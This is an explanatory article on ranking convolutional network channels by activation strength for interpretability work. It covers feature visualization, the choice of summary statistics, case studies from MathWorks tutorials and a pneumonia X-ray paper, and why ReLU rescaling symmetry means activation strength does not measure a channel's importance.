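# Ranking Channels by Activation Strength to Choose Which Units to Inspect

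## Channels, activations and the problem of choosing which to study

Activation ranking is a way to choose which parts of an image-recognition network to examine. A researcher runs a test image through the network, orders the components of one layer by how strongly they respond, and then studies a few, typically the strongest, the weakest and some from the middle. The method is used in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use it because these networks have far more components than anyone can study one at a time, and because the network already computes the response strengths when it processes an image.

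The networks discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which take an image as grids of pixel values and produce a score for each class on a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or types of scene. Training on labelled images sets the network's weights. A convenient example is VGG-16, one of the designs introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). It is old, but its structure is simple and interpretability researchers have studied it a great deal.

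### From pixels to a class score

VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 64 filters, each a small block of 27 weights covering 3 by 3 pixels in all three colours. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the whole image.

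Each sum passes through a function called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A sum of 4.1 stays 4.1; a sum of −2.3 becomes 0. For filter *k* at position (*x*, *y*), the whole calculation is

a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(c, i, j) · v_c(x+i, y+j))

where v_c is input grid number *c*, w_k holds the filter's weights, b_k is its bias, and the sum runs over every input grid and the nine positions of the 3-by-3 window. A channel is one of these parallel detectors, applied at every position of the image. The grid of values that it produces for a given image is its activation map.

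The second layer does the same with the 64 activation maps of the first layer in place of the three colour grids, so each of its filters has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Quinton and Chin explain in lecture slides on convolutional networks that a filter spans all the maps at once because responding to a composition of simpler features requires the maps of several of them. The network also shrinks its maps five times, keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block. The thirteenth and last convolutional layer, known as conv5_3, has 512 channels, each with an activation map of only 14 by 14 values. Each value in these maps depends on a window of the original image 196 pixels wide, which is most of the picture.

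Three fully connected layers follow, in which every input value feeds every output. The last layer produces 1,000 scores called logits, one per class. A final function, softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the logits as the evidence for each class. The distinction between logits and probabilities matters in practice because a class's probability can rise when the logits of other classes fall, even if its own logit doesn't change.

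Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021) use "unit", "filter", "channel" and "neuron" interchangeably in *PCACE*, a paper on ranking the components of a network, and remark that there seems to be no consensus on the terms. It helps to distinguish some of them. Olah and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one channel at one position. A unit is any single component chosen for study, whether a channel, a neuron or something that an auxiliary network has extracted from the layer. VGG-16 computes about 13.5 million values in its convolutional layers for one image, so studying it neuron by neuron is infeasible. Since all the neurons in a channel share the same weights, the channel is the natural thing to study instead.

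### Two ways of looking at a channel

Suppose someone wants to know what channel 150 of a layer responds to. Beyond the first layer, the channel's weights are little help because they apply to other activation maps, not to pixels. Researchers look at images instead, which they get in two ways.

A feature visualization is an image synthesized to activate a chosen unit strongly. The procedure keeps the trained weights fixed and searches for the image that maximizes the channel's total activation, the sum of a_k(x, y) over all positions. It starts from random noise, computes how the total would change with each pixel, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the total, and repeats. Without constraints, this tends to produce fine, meaningless patterns to which the network still responds strongly. Practitioners therefore penalize sharp differences between neighbouring pixels,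 for example, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns survive. How natural the result looks depends a good deal on the constraints chosen.

A dataset example is a real image that activates the unit strongly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, ran validation images through their network and, for each channel they displayed, showed the nine strongest activations with the image patches that caused them. Real images offer variety, and a researcher can also look up images that activate the channel moderately or hardly at all. Their weakness is that things often appear together in photographs. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the example of a channel whose top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, so the channel may respond to the dog, the ball or both. Zeiler and Fergus found a real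 case in their fifth layer, where the top patches for one channel seemed to have little in common. Projecting the activations back to pixels showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background.

Synthesized images and dataset examples can each correct a misreading of the other. Olah and colleagues describe a channel in GoogLeNet (a Google image classifier, also called Inception V1) whose synthesized image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When they changed the procedure to produce several different images, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to fur texture. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture were close to those of dog fur. Another unit in the same network responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies, and further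 inspection did not reveal a single concept that covered them all. Interpreting one channel fairly therefore takes several synthesized images, a page of photographs and some time trying to disprove the first guess.

### The number of channels

VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its convolutional layers: 64 in each of the first two layers, 128 in each of the next two, 256 in each of the next three and 512 in each of the last six. *Learned Features* similarly counts more than 5,000 channels in Inception V1. Showing one synthesized image and four photographs for high activation, and the same for negative activation, takes ten images per channel. That makes 42,240 images for VGG-16 and more than 50,000 for Inception V1.

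Producing visualizations of every channel is easier than finding people to study them. Olah and colleagues published visualizations of all GoogLeNet's channels in an appendix. At ten minutes a channel, which is not much given the dog-fur case, studying VGG-16 would take 704 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Casacuberta and colleagues call it unfeasible to apply such methods to all of the thousands of neurons in an architecture and analyse the results. That is perhaps too strong for a quick look at each channel, but it seems right for careful study.

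Labelling channels automatically reduces the work of inspecting them. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) analysed a VGG-16 trained to recognize 365 types of scene. They marked the image regions where each channel's activation was in its top 1 per cent and compared them with the regions that a separate segmentation model assigned to 1,825 visual concepts. They then labelled each channel with the concept that had the best overlap. This method identified channel 150 of conv5_3 as an airplane detector, although the network was not trained with airplane labels. On a different set of photographs, a threshold on that channel's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups).

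This method covers every channel, but it gives each one only a word, and only where the list of concepts contains a suitable one. *Learned Features* reports that in a VGG network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of objects, an earlier version of the method found no matching concept for 193 of the 512 channels in conv5_3. Counting channels individually also ignores how they work together, and conv5_3 alone has 130,816 possible pairs. Anyone who wants to understand such a network in any detail therefore has to leave most of it unexamined, and needs a rule for choosing which part to look at.

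### What a unit responds to, and what its response does

Everything so far concerns what makes a channel respond, not what the network does with the response. Bau and colleagues give the example of a unit that activates on trees. The correlation could be spurious, or the unit could have a causal role in how the network handles trees, and looking at more photographs of trees would not show which.

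Neuroscientists met this problem decades earlier. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in the visual cortex of cats respond better to oriented bars and to edges between light and dark than to spots of light. Researchers generally came to assume that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, thought this inference was far from obvious. They pointed out that boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in visual cortex prefer bars and edges, and that the same cells also respond, less strongly, to gradual changes of light.

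In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a small artificial network to determine the curvature of simple geometrical surfaces from their shading. Its units developed response patterns surprisingly similar to those of cortical cells in the cat. An experimenter who recorded from such a unit without knowing the network's task would probably have called it an edge detector, although the network was computing curvature. The result shows that one response pattern is compatible with quite different functions, but it doesn't show that the cat's cells also compute curvature. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that to determine a neuron's function, one must also consider its connections to later stages of processing, which they called its projective field.

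Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, extend the terms "receptive field" and "projective field" to image classifiers. A unit's receptive field is its sensitivity to the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. (Simonyan and Zisserman use "receptive field" more narrowly, for the size of the window that a filter covers. Here it includes what in the image drives the unit as well as where.) Together, the two fields determine the unit's contribution to a given output, which Melander and colleagues measure. They write that activations reflect only the receptive-field stage.

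Activation strength cannot by itself measure a channel's effect on the output, because a channel's activation map depends only on the image and on the weights up to and including its own layer. If every later weight were replaced with a random number, the network would classify at random and the channel's effect on each logit would be entirely different, but its activation map would be the same as before on every image. Activation strength may still be indirect evidence of a channel's effect, since training adjusts early and late weights together and a network might tend to use channels that respond strongly, but whether it does is an empirical question.

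Zeiler and Fergus found one example in which the most active channel responded to a different part of the image from the part that most affected the classifier. They slid a grey square over a photograph of a car and recorded both the classifier's output and the activation of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. The channel responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

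### Ways of choosing

The simplest rule is to choose channels at random, as Zeiler and Fergus did for their best-known figure, which shows channels from layers 2 to 5.

Another way to choose channels is by their relation to a class. Casacuberta and colleagues feed the network a set of images, usually all of one class, and record each channel's activation map and the logit of the correct class. They then rank the layer's channels by the strongest correlation, linear or not, that they can find between the map and the logit. For handwritten digits, they used 500 images of each digit, which gave a separate ranking for each digit.

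Bau and colleagues chose units by their effect on the network's output. They set one unit of conv5_3 at a time to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how much accuracy the network lost on each type of scene. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

A researcher can also choose channels by activation, as Zeiler and Fergus did when they needed a single channel to track while a grey square covered different parts of an image. Activation ranking extends this to a whole layer. The researcher runs one image through the network once, reduces each channel's activation map to a single number, sorts the channels by that number, and works down the list.

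## How channels are ranked on a test image

Activation ranking needs only a few lines of code. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer of the network and a test image.
2. Give the image the size and pixel scaling that the network expects.
3. Run the image through the network as far as the chosen layer, and keep that layer's activation maps.
4. Reduce each map to a single number, the channel's activation strength.
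5. Sort the channels by that number.
6. Pick some channels from the sorted list and inspect them.

A GitHub script by the programmer htoyryla, from 2018 or earlier, carries out the first five steps. It uses VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. By default it scales the image to 800 pixels, subtracts a fixed average colour, and runs the network up to the layer relu4_2, which has 512 channels. For each channel, it squares all the values in the map, adds them up and takes the square root. It then prints the channels with the highest results, ten by default, for the user to inspect.

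A researcher can inspect a channel by enlarging its map and laying it over the photograph, which shows where in this image the channel responded, or by looking at a feature visualization or a page of dataset examples. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that their ranking depends on the class under study, but a channel's synthesized image does not. Similarly, using a different test image changes which channels a researcher looks at, but not the feature visualization of each channel.

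### Reducing a map to one number

Step 4 discards nearly all of the information in the map, and there are several ways to do it. For a map with N values a₁, …, a_N, three common choices are:

- maximum = the largest of a₁, …, a_N
- mean = (a₁ + … + a_N) / N
- L2 norm = √(a₁² + … + a_N²)

The maximum depends only on the channel's strongest response, so one very good match anywhere in the image makes it high. The mean is high if the channel responds over much of the image, so a large area of grass or sky can raise it. The sum gives the same order as the mean because all the maps in a layer have the same number of positions. The L2 norm gives large values extra weight by squaring them, but many moderate values can also add up to a high score.

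Suppose that a layer has four channels, each with a 2-by-2 map:

| Channel | Map | Maximum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum ranks the four channels in the order A, C, B, D. The mean gives B, A, C, D, and the L2 norm gives A, B, C, D. Someone with time to study two channels would choose A and C by the maximum, but A and B by either of the other measures. B, which responds evenly across the whole image, ranks first by the mean and third by the maximum.

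The squared L2 norm equals N times the sum of the squared mean and the variance. For A, the mean is 2 and the variance is 12, so the squared norm is 4 × (4 + 12) = 64. B has zero variance, so its squared norm of 36 comes entirely from the mean.

How strongly the L2 norm favours coverage over a high peak depends on the size of the map. A map with a single peak of height v and zeros elsewhere has a norm of v, while a map with the value u at all N positions has a norm of u√N. On a 2-by-2 map, a lone peak therefore outranks a uniform response only if it is more than twice as high. On the 14-by-14 maps of VGG-16's last convolutional layer, it must be more than 14 times as high, or more than 196 times if the researcher ranks by the mean. For a square image 800 pixels wide, htoyryla's script produces 100-by-100 maps, on which the peak must be more than 100 times as high to rank first by L2 norm.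 Enlarging the photograph can therefore change the ranking.

Some evidence on how much the choice matters in practice comes from related tasks. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, grouped images that produce similar activations across a whole layer, and compared several ways of summarizing each activation map. In an early layer of Inception V3, an image classifier, the maximum grouped photographs that had an artificial white background with others that merely had bright areas. The mean split the white-background images into three groups of their own. The mean combined with the standard deviation, which measures how unevenly the response is spread, put most of them in one group. This is expected from the definitions, since a white patch and a white background can produce the same maximum but cover different amounts of the image. The mean isn't necessarily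 better for ranking channels, especially if the object of interest is small.

Researchers also choose between the sum and the maximum when they start with a channel and look for images that activate it. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) notes that the two select different images for the same channel, and describes the sum as better suited to lower-level concepts and the maximum to higher-level ones. That seems plausible for textures, which cover areas, and for objects, which sit in one place. But to follow this advice, researchers have to guess what kind of concept the channel represents before they see the images.

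### Reading values before or after ReLU

Software often lets the user read a layer either before or after ReLU. Suppose that the four channels had the following values before ReLU, which turn into the maps above once ReLU has set the negatives to zero:

| Channel | Map before ReLU | Maximum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, −6, −6, −6 | 8 | −2.5 | 13.1 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
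| C | 5, 1, −1, −1 | 5 | 1 | 5.3 |
| D | −7, −7, −7, −7 | −7 | −7 | 14 |

The maximum gives the same order as before. ReLU doesn't change positive values, so it can only affect the order of channels that have no positive values, which it ties at zero. The mean now puts A behind C, because the three negative values outweigh the peak. The order under the L2 norm changes most. D is now first because squaring removes the minus sign, even though D passes only zeros to the next layer.

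Averaging before ReLU also causes a problem for channels that detect edges, because their positive and negative responses can cancel. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right turns the pixel row 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0 into 0, 9, 0, −9, 0. The filter responds to both edges of the bright strip, yet the mean is zero. After ReLU, the values are 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 and the mean is 1.8.

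This cancellation happens on any image if the filter's weights add up to zero, as they do in a typical edge filter. Apart from pixels near the border, the filter multiplies every pixel by each of its weights exactly once, so the map's total is roughly the sum of the pixels times the sum of the weights. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector. It proposes taking the maximum within blocks of the map and then averaging those maxima, but adds that a plain mean may be enough if the values come from after ReLU.

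In a network with ReLU, it is usually better to rank channels by their values after the ReLU, because those are the values the next layer receives. A published ranking is hard to reproduce unless its author states both the statistic and whether it was computed before or after the ReLU.

### The strongest channel on a photograph of a face

The full procedure is in *Visualize Activations of a Convolutional Neural Network*, a tutorial from MathWorks, which makes the MATLAB programming environment. The tutorial applies it to SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, using a photograph of a face as the test image.

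The first convolutional layer has 64 channels. The tutorial displays their maps as an 8-by-8 grid of grey tiles, in which white marks strong positive values and black marks strong negative ones. Channel 22, which MathWorks examines more closely, is bright where the photograph is red. The code then finds the maximum of each map and returns the channel with the highest maximum. This channel responds to edges, with positive values where light is on the left and dark is on the right, and negative values for the reverse. According to MathWorks, most convolutional networks learn to detect colour and edges in their first convolutional layer, so both channels are typical.

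The ranking is less useful in a deeper layer, fire6-squeeze1x1, which has 48 channels. The same line of code returns the channel with the highest value, which MathWorks describes as "not as interesting for detailed features as some others". This channel has strong negative as well as positive values, and MathWorks suggests that it may respond to faces. The tutorial then stops using the ranking. MathWorks looks over the grid of all 48 maps, notices some channels that might be responding to eyes, and selects channels 14 and 47 without giving their ranks.

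"Interesting" here roughly means specific and easy to recognize. The maximum doesn't measure that and wasn't designed to. The tutorial also doesn't establish which channels are more useful to the network. A channel that responds to whole faces could matter either more or less to the classification than one that responds to eyes.

MathWorks next looks at the activations of channels 14 and 47 after ReLU, where the bright areas line up more clearly with facial features. (Ranking the whole layer after ReLU would have given the same strongest channel, since its maximum was positive.) MathWorks then tests the guess about eyes on a second photograph, of a face with one eye closed, and concludes from the maps that both channels respond to individual eyes and, to some degree, to the area around the mouth.

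This is a sensible test because it changes the feature in question and leaves most of the face alone, but it is limited. The code rescales the maps for each photograph separately, so the brightest point is white in both. A viewer can compare the open eye with the closed eye within the second photograph, but can't tell from the brightness whether a channel's response fell overall. The response around the mouth suggests that "eye detector" is too narrow a label, and photographs of other round, dark objects might have shown responses to those too. MathWorks also writes that the network has learned that eyes are useful for telling classes apart. The tutorial doesn't test this, which would require changing the channels and measuring the effect on the class scores.

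The rescaling affects the first-layer pictures too. In the grid, all 64 maps share one grey scale, so a mostly grey tile indicates a weak response. When the tutorial enlarges a single channel, it shows that channel's lowest value as black and its highest as white. A weak channel then looks as vivid as the strongest one in the layer, so the ranking has to come from the activation values.

The result looks more favourable in a second tutorial, MathWorks' *Explore Network Predictions Using Deep Learning Visualization Techniques*. GoogLeNet correctly classifies a photograph of a golden retriever. The layer under study has 1,024 channels, each with a 7-by-7 map, and the tutorial calls inspecting them all impractical. It selects the channel with the highest maximum activation, which responds at the dog's head. Methods that test which parts of the picture affect the class score also highlight the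 head, particularly the ear. But with 49 positions and 1,024 channels, many other channels may well be active there too, so the agreement doesn't single this one out. It is also weak evidence for MathWorks' remark that the layer as a whole picks out more complex features.

### Strongest channels in a chest X-ray study

Applied papers sometimes include a picture of the strongest channel alongside their main results. In *Transfer Learning with Deep Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) for Pneumonia Detection*, Rahman, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020) took four networks trained on everyday photographs (AlexNet, ResNet18, DenseNet201 and SqueezeNet) and trained them further on chest X-rays. Their dataset had 5,247 X-rays: 1,341 of normal lungs, 2,561 of bacterial pneumonia and 1,345 of viral pneumonia.

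For each network, one figure shows the maps of the first convolutional layer, the strongest channel, a set of maps from a deep layer and a single deep map. Rahman and colleagues report that the strongest channel responds positively to edges that are light on the left and dark on the right, and negatively to the reverse. They refer to "this channel", although each of the four networks has its own strongest channel. Their wording is almost identical to that of the MathWorks face tutorial.

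The study tested classification. DenseNet201 did best, with an accuracy of 98 per cent at separating normal lungs from pneumonia, 95 per cent at separating bacterial from viral pneumonia, and 93.3 per cent at separating all three groups. The other networks reached between 94.5 and 96.4 per cent on the first task.

Rahman and colleagues did not test the channels in the figure, either by removing them or by comparing their responses to healthy and diseased lungs. They also do not give channel numbers or say which X-ray the maps come from. An edge detector in a first layer would respond to the outline of a rib much as it does to the outline of a face, so the finding has little to do with pneumonia and cannot explain why DenseNet201 did better than the other networks. Rahman and colleagues never claim that these channels are important, but a reader who sees the figure in a paper with 98 per cent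 accuracy might still take it as an account of how the network recognizes the disease.

### Ranking at each position, and over many images

Channels can also be compared at every position, instead of after reducing each map to one number. Mott and Tomsett (2019), in *Illuminated Decision Trees with Lucid*, trained a small network to distinguish two kinds of white blood cell, eosinophils and lymphocytes, in microscope images of 100 by 100 pixels. They ran one image of an eosinophil through the network and looked at a layer with 128 channels, each with a 10 by 10 map. At each of the 100 positions, they found the channel with the highest value and drew its feature visualization there, making it larger when the response was stronger. They call the result a "best channel image".

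The display keeps the positions of activations, so it showed that channel 44 was responding largely to the background of the picture and not to the cell. A plain ranking could have put that channel near the top without showing why.

The variant also omits some channels. For the four channels in the tables, it shows A in one corner and B in the other three. It omits C, which ranks second by maximum activation, because at every position another channel is stronger. A 10-by-10 map has only 100 positions, so at least 28 of the 128 channels must be missing.

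Mott and Tomsett also trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, on their network's activations. The tree's first test separates the two cell types by the value of channel 9 at one position. Training selected that value because it differs between the types, a difference that a high value on one image of one cell would not show.

Other methods use many images instead of one. *ChannelExplorer* (2025), a tool for studying how well a network separates its classes, reduces each map to a summary value and shows the values in a grid with a row for each channel and a column for each image. Thousands of rows are hard to read, so the user can sort them, for example by how much a channel's values vary or how far apart they are for different classes. Summit, another visualization system, ranks channels over whole classes.

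Recent work on image generators also selects units by activation strength. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate part of a larger network using many features, few of which are active at a time. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, and the researchers visualize 256 of them. For each text prompt, they record each feature's maximum activation across the image patches. They then select features based on the mean and standard deviation of these maxima across prompts, and on how often a feature is among the 128 most active. The first step is the same as in the MathWorks tutorials, but the selection combines results from multiple prompts instead of relying on one.

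### From "strongly active" to "important"

The main reason to rank channels on one image is that it takes little computation, only part of a single forward pass. Removing channels one at a time, as Bau and colleagues did in one layer, is more direct but much slower. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) point out in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* that it requires one evaluation on a set of training images for every channel. Finding the best group of channels to keep in VGG-16 would be impossible, they note, because it would mean trying 2 to the power of 4,224 combinations.

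Activation ranking also needs no labels. Casacuberta and colleagues need images of a known class for their ranking, and measuring lost accuracy requires the correct answers, but activation ranking works on any picture, including one that belongs to none of the network's classes. Two people using the same network, image and statistic will also get the same list, whereas they might pick different channels if they chose by eye from a grid of maps. Activation ranking is a reasonable place to start when looking for a few channels that respond to something in a given picture.

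Problems begin when people read the list as an order of importance. Molchanov and colleagues, who wanted to make networks faster by removing channels, call it "reasonable to assume" that a feature detector with small activation is not important for the task, and they test mean activation as one of their criteria. Bäuerle and colleagues write that the input with the highest activation generally shows what is most important to the network, though they warn that small, strongly activating samples can compromise this. *ChannelExplorer* claims that a channel that activates only sporadically, across all images of all the selected classes, does not contribute to the final task.

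Importance, in the sense that matters here, is the size of the change in some stated measure of the network's behaviour when someone removes the channel or fixes its value. To get from "this channel is the most active on this image" to "this channel is the most important", one needs something like the following premises:

1. Activation values are comparable between channels.
2. Later layers use each channel in proportion to its value.
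3. No other unit would take over if the channel were gone.
4. The test image is representative of the images that the conclusion is about.

Sorting the list depends on the first premise, that activations are comparable across channels. This premise fails if the channels' activations are on different scales, so that 8 is routine for one channel while 5 is exceptionally high for another.

The second concerns the weights in the next layer. If a unit there multiplies A's peak of 8 by 0.1 and C's peak of 5 by 2, it receives 0.8 from A and 10 from C. Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of three pictures to see what the classifier in a real network depended on. In the photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the strongest channel responded to the face of a Pomeranian, and covering the face sharply lowered the probability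 of that class. In the third, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the classifier was sensitive to a dog, which they attribute to the classifier's use of several channels. Three pictures are too few to establish how often the strongest channel responds to what the classifier depends on, but two of them show that it doesn't always do so.

The third premise can fail even when the first two hold. If two channels respond to the same eye and later layers use both, removing either one may change very little. The ranking would place both near the top, but it cannot show that they overlap.

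The fourth premise is needed to conclude which channels the network relies on in general, but not to describe what happened on one image. A photograph of a face puts channels that respond to faces high in the ranking, and a photograph of a lorry would produce a different list.

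## Whether activation values can be compared between channels

Comparing activation values within a single channel is reasonable, because the same weights produce all of them. A simple argument against comparing them between channels is that, in a network with ReLU, editing the weights can make one channel's activations ten times larger without changing any of the network's outputs. *ChannelExplorer* justifies comparing channels by the size of their activations on the ground that "the magnitudes represent the presence of features in the input".

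### Rescaling a channel without changing the network

The argument depends on one property of ReLU. Multiplying its input by a positive number s multiplies its output by s:

ReLU(s · z) = s · ReLU(z) for every s > 0

If z is positive, both sides equal s · z. If z is zero or negative, both sides are zero. Now multiply all the incoming weights of channel *k*, and its bias, by s. Every sum in its map becomes s times as large, and so does every activation:

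max(0, s · b_k + Σ s · w_k · v) = s · max(0, b_k + Σ w_k · v) = s · a_k

A unit in the next layer multiplies a_k by an outgoing weight u. Dividing u by s cancels the scaling of a_k by s, because (u / s) · (s · a_k) = u · a_k. Every later value, including every logit, is then unchanged for every possible image. This also works with pooling, because multiplying four values by s multiplies the largest of them by s.

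The four channels in the earlier tables had maximum activations of 8 (A), 5 (C), 3 (B) and 0 (D). Suppose B's 3 comes from an input of 2, an incoming weight of 1 and a bias of 1, and its outgoing weight to a unit in the next layer is 4. That unit receives 3 × 4 = 12 from B. Rescaling B with s = 10 raises its incoming weight and bias to 10 and lowers its outgoing weight to 0.4. B's activation becomes 10 × 2 + 10 = 30, the highest in the layer, but the next unit still receives 30 × 0.4 = 12. On another image, where B's input is −2, the sum before ReLU is −1 in the original network and −10 in the rescaled one, and ReLU turns both into 0.

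Each channel can have its own factor, so one can choose factors that put all the channels active on a given image in any order. A channel at zero stays at zero after rescaling, and the shape of each map stays the same. Rescaling also preserves the order in which images activate a channel, so a page of dataset examples doesn't depend on the channel's scale. The effect of removing a channel doesn't change either, and removing B takes 12 from the next unit in both versions of the network. Because rescaling changes activation strength but not importance, no ranking by activation strength alone can be a ranking of importance in general.

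*Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015), a paper on training networks, defines this operation for any ReLU unit and calls two networks "rescaling equivalent" if a series of such changes turns one into the other. *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) applies the same operation to networks in practical use. Phones run a network faster if its weights are 8-bit integers, which allow only 256 values, and a whole layer often shares one scale. If one channel in such a layer has weights between −128 and 128 and another has weights between −0.5 and 0.5, all of the second channel's weights round to zero.

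Something like this happens in MobileNetV2, an image classifier designed for phones. Nagel and colleagues found that weight ranges differed strongly between its channels, and that converting the network to 8 bits reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 71.72 to 0.12 per cent. They corrected this by rescaling each channel. Let r₁ be the range of a channel's incoming weights and r₂ the range of its outgoing weights. They divide the incoming weights by s = √(r₁ / r₂) and multiply the outgoing weights by s, so that both have the range √(r₁ · r₂). A channel with ranges of 128 and 0.5 ends up with 8 on both sides, and its activations become 16 times smaller. Rescaling left the network's full-precision accuracy at 71.70 per cent and raised its 8-bit accuracy from 0.11 to 69.91 per cent.

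Nagel and colleagues did not rank channels, but someone who ranked them by activation strength on a photograph could get a different order after this step than before it, even though the two networks are equally accurate and, apart from rounding, give the same outputs.

Channels start out more uneven in some network designs than in others. ResNet18, another image classifier, lost only half a percentage point of accuracy when Nagel and colleagues converted it directly to 8 bits, which suggests its channels differ much less than MobileNetV2's.

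### What training does to a channel's scale

A good reply to all this is that people rank the channels of a trained network, without first multiplying them by random factors, and training may produce sensible scales by itself.

A network that has trained well probably didn't start with wildly uneven scales across its units. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the network's error. Two networks that compute the same function can train differently, because rescaling a unit to make a weight smaller makes that weight's gradient larger. Some of the evidence that this matters comes from Neyshabur and colleagues, who trained networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units on four image datasets. One version started from the usual kind of random weights, which give all units in a layer incoming weights of similar size.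 In the other, they rescaled 2,000 randomly picked hidden units by ten times a random number. Both versions computed the same function at the start, but gradient descent did much worse on the rescaled one, in many cases so badly that its error didn't fit on the plots.

The symmetry also limits how far a scale can drift during training. Since the error doesn't depend on s, its derivative with respect to s is zero, which gives

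Σ w · ∂L/∂w = Σ u · ∂L/∂u

where L is the error, the left-hand sum runs over a channel's incoming weights and its bias, and the right-hand sum runs over its outgoing weights. If training changes every weight in proportion to its negative gradient, in infinitely small steps, then the sum of the squared incoming weights and bias changes at the same rate as the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Their difference stays what it was at the start. *G-SGD* (2018), another paper on training ReLU networks, cites a proof along these lines that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps keeps the layers balanced. Real training takes larger steps, so the balance is only approximate.

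Weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all squared weights, also pushes in the same direction. Suppose a channel's squared incoming weights add up to 16 and its squared outgoing weights to 1, for a total of 17. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones reduces the total to 4 + 4 = 8 without changing the outputs. The penalty is lowest when the two sums are equal, so weight decay favours one scale among all those that give the same outputs.

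When incoming and outgoing weights are balanced this way, a channel with strong connections on both sides has larger activations than one with weak connections, so a high activation is fairly weak evidence of a large effect on the next layer. A strongly connected channel that matches the image only slightly can have a lower activation than a weakly connected one that matches it well, and still contribute more to the next layer.

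Many newer networks use batch normalization, which was introduced after VGG-16. During training, it subtracts each channel's mean over a batch of images and divides by the channel's standard deviation, which gives all channels the same mean and spread. It then multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β, both of which differ between channels. Nagel and colleagues treat β as the channel's mean before ReLU and γ as its standard deviation. Assuming a normal distribution, they calculate the average activation after ReLU from these two numbers alone. With β = 0 and γ = 1 it is about 0.4, and with β = 3 and γ = 1 it is about 3.0. The second channel would usually rank above the first, and this can be predicted without running any images. Multiplying a channel's γ and β by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 also leaves the outputs unchanged, so batch normalization moves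 the free factor into γ and β but does not remove it.

Some networks restrict the rescaling. With a residual connection, a block of layers adds its output to its input. Many blocks then add to the same channel and many later blocks read from it, so the factor cancels only if it is applied in all of them. Nagel and colleagues therefore rescaled only the channels inside each block. MobileNetV2 also uses ReLU6, which cuts off values above 6. Nagel and colleagues had to replace it with ordinary ReLU first, because each rescaled channel would have needed its own cut-off. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) lists PReLU, which multiplies negative values by a learned slope, as another function that permits rescaling. The sigmoid, which squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1, does not permit it. Rescaling requires the output to grow tenfold when the input does, but raising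 the sigmoid's input from 1 to 10 raises its output only from 0.73 to 0.99995.

Channels can have different scales even when nobody can change those scales freely. In a language model, every layer adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Caples and Neuhaus write in a post on the forum LessWrong that the entries of this list should in principle be about the same size, but in practice they vary widely. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had ruled out several explanations and were left with Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. If that is right, the differences come from the training method and have little to do with what the model represents.

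### Channels that are high on every image

A channel can also rank high because it has a large constant part. For example, a channel with β = 3 and γ = 0.5 has values around 3 almost everywhere before ReLU, and under the normal approximation 99.865 per cent of them are above β − 3γ = 1.5. This channel will rank above most channels that are usually at zero and sometimes reach 2, whatever the test image shows. The useful information is how far its values depart from 3, which can't be seen from the ranking.

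Much of the constant can be moved into the next layer's biases. Nagel and colleagues subtract β − 3γ from the activations of such channels and add that amount, multiplied by the outgoing weights, to those biases. In the example, the channel's typical value falls from 3 to 1.5, and the next layer receives almost the same sums as before, with slight differences because a few values are below 1.5. In MobileNetV2, the operation reduced full-precision accuracy from 71.70 to 71.57 per cent. So a channel's offset, like its scale, depends partly on which layer's parameters happen to hold it.

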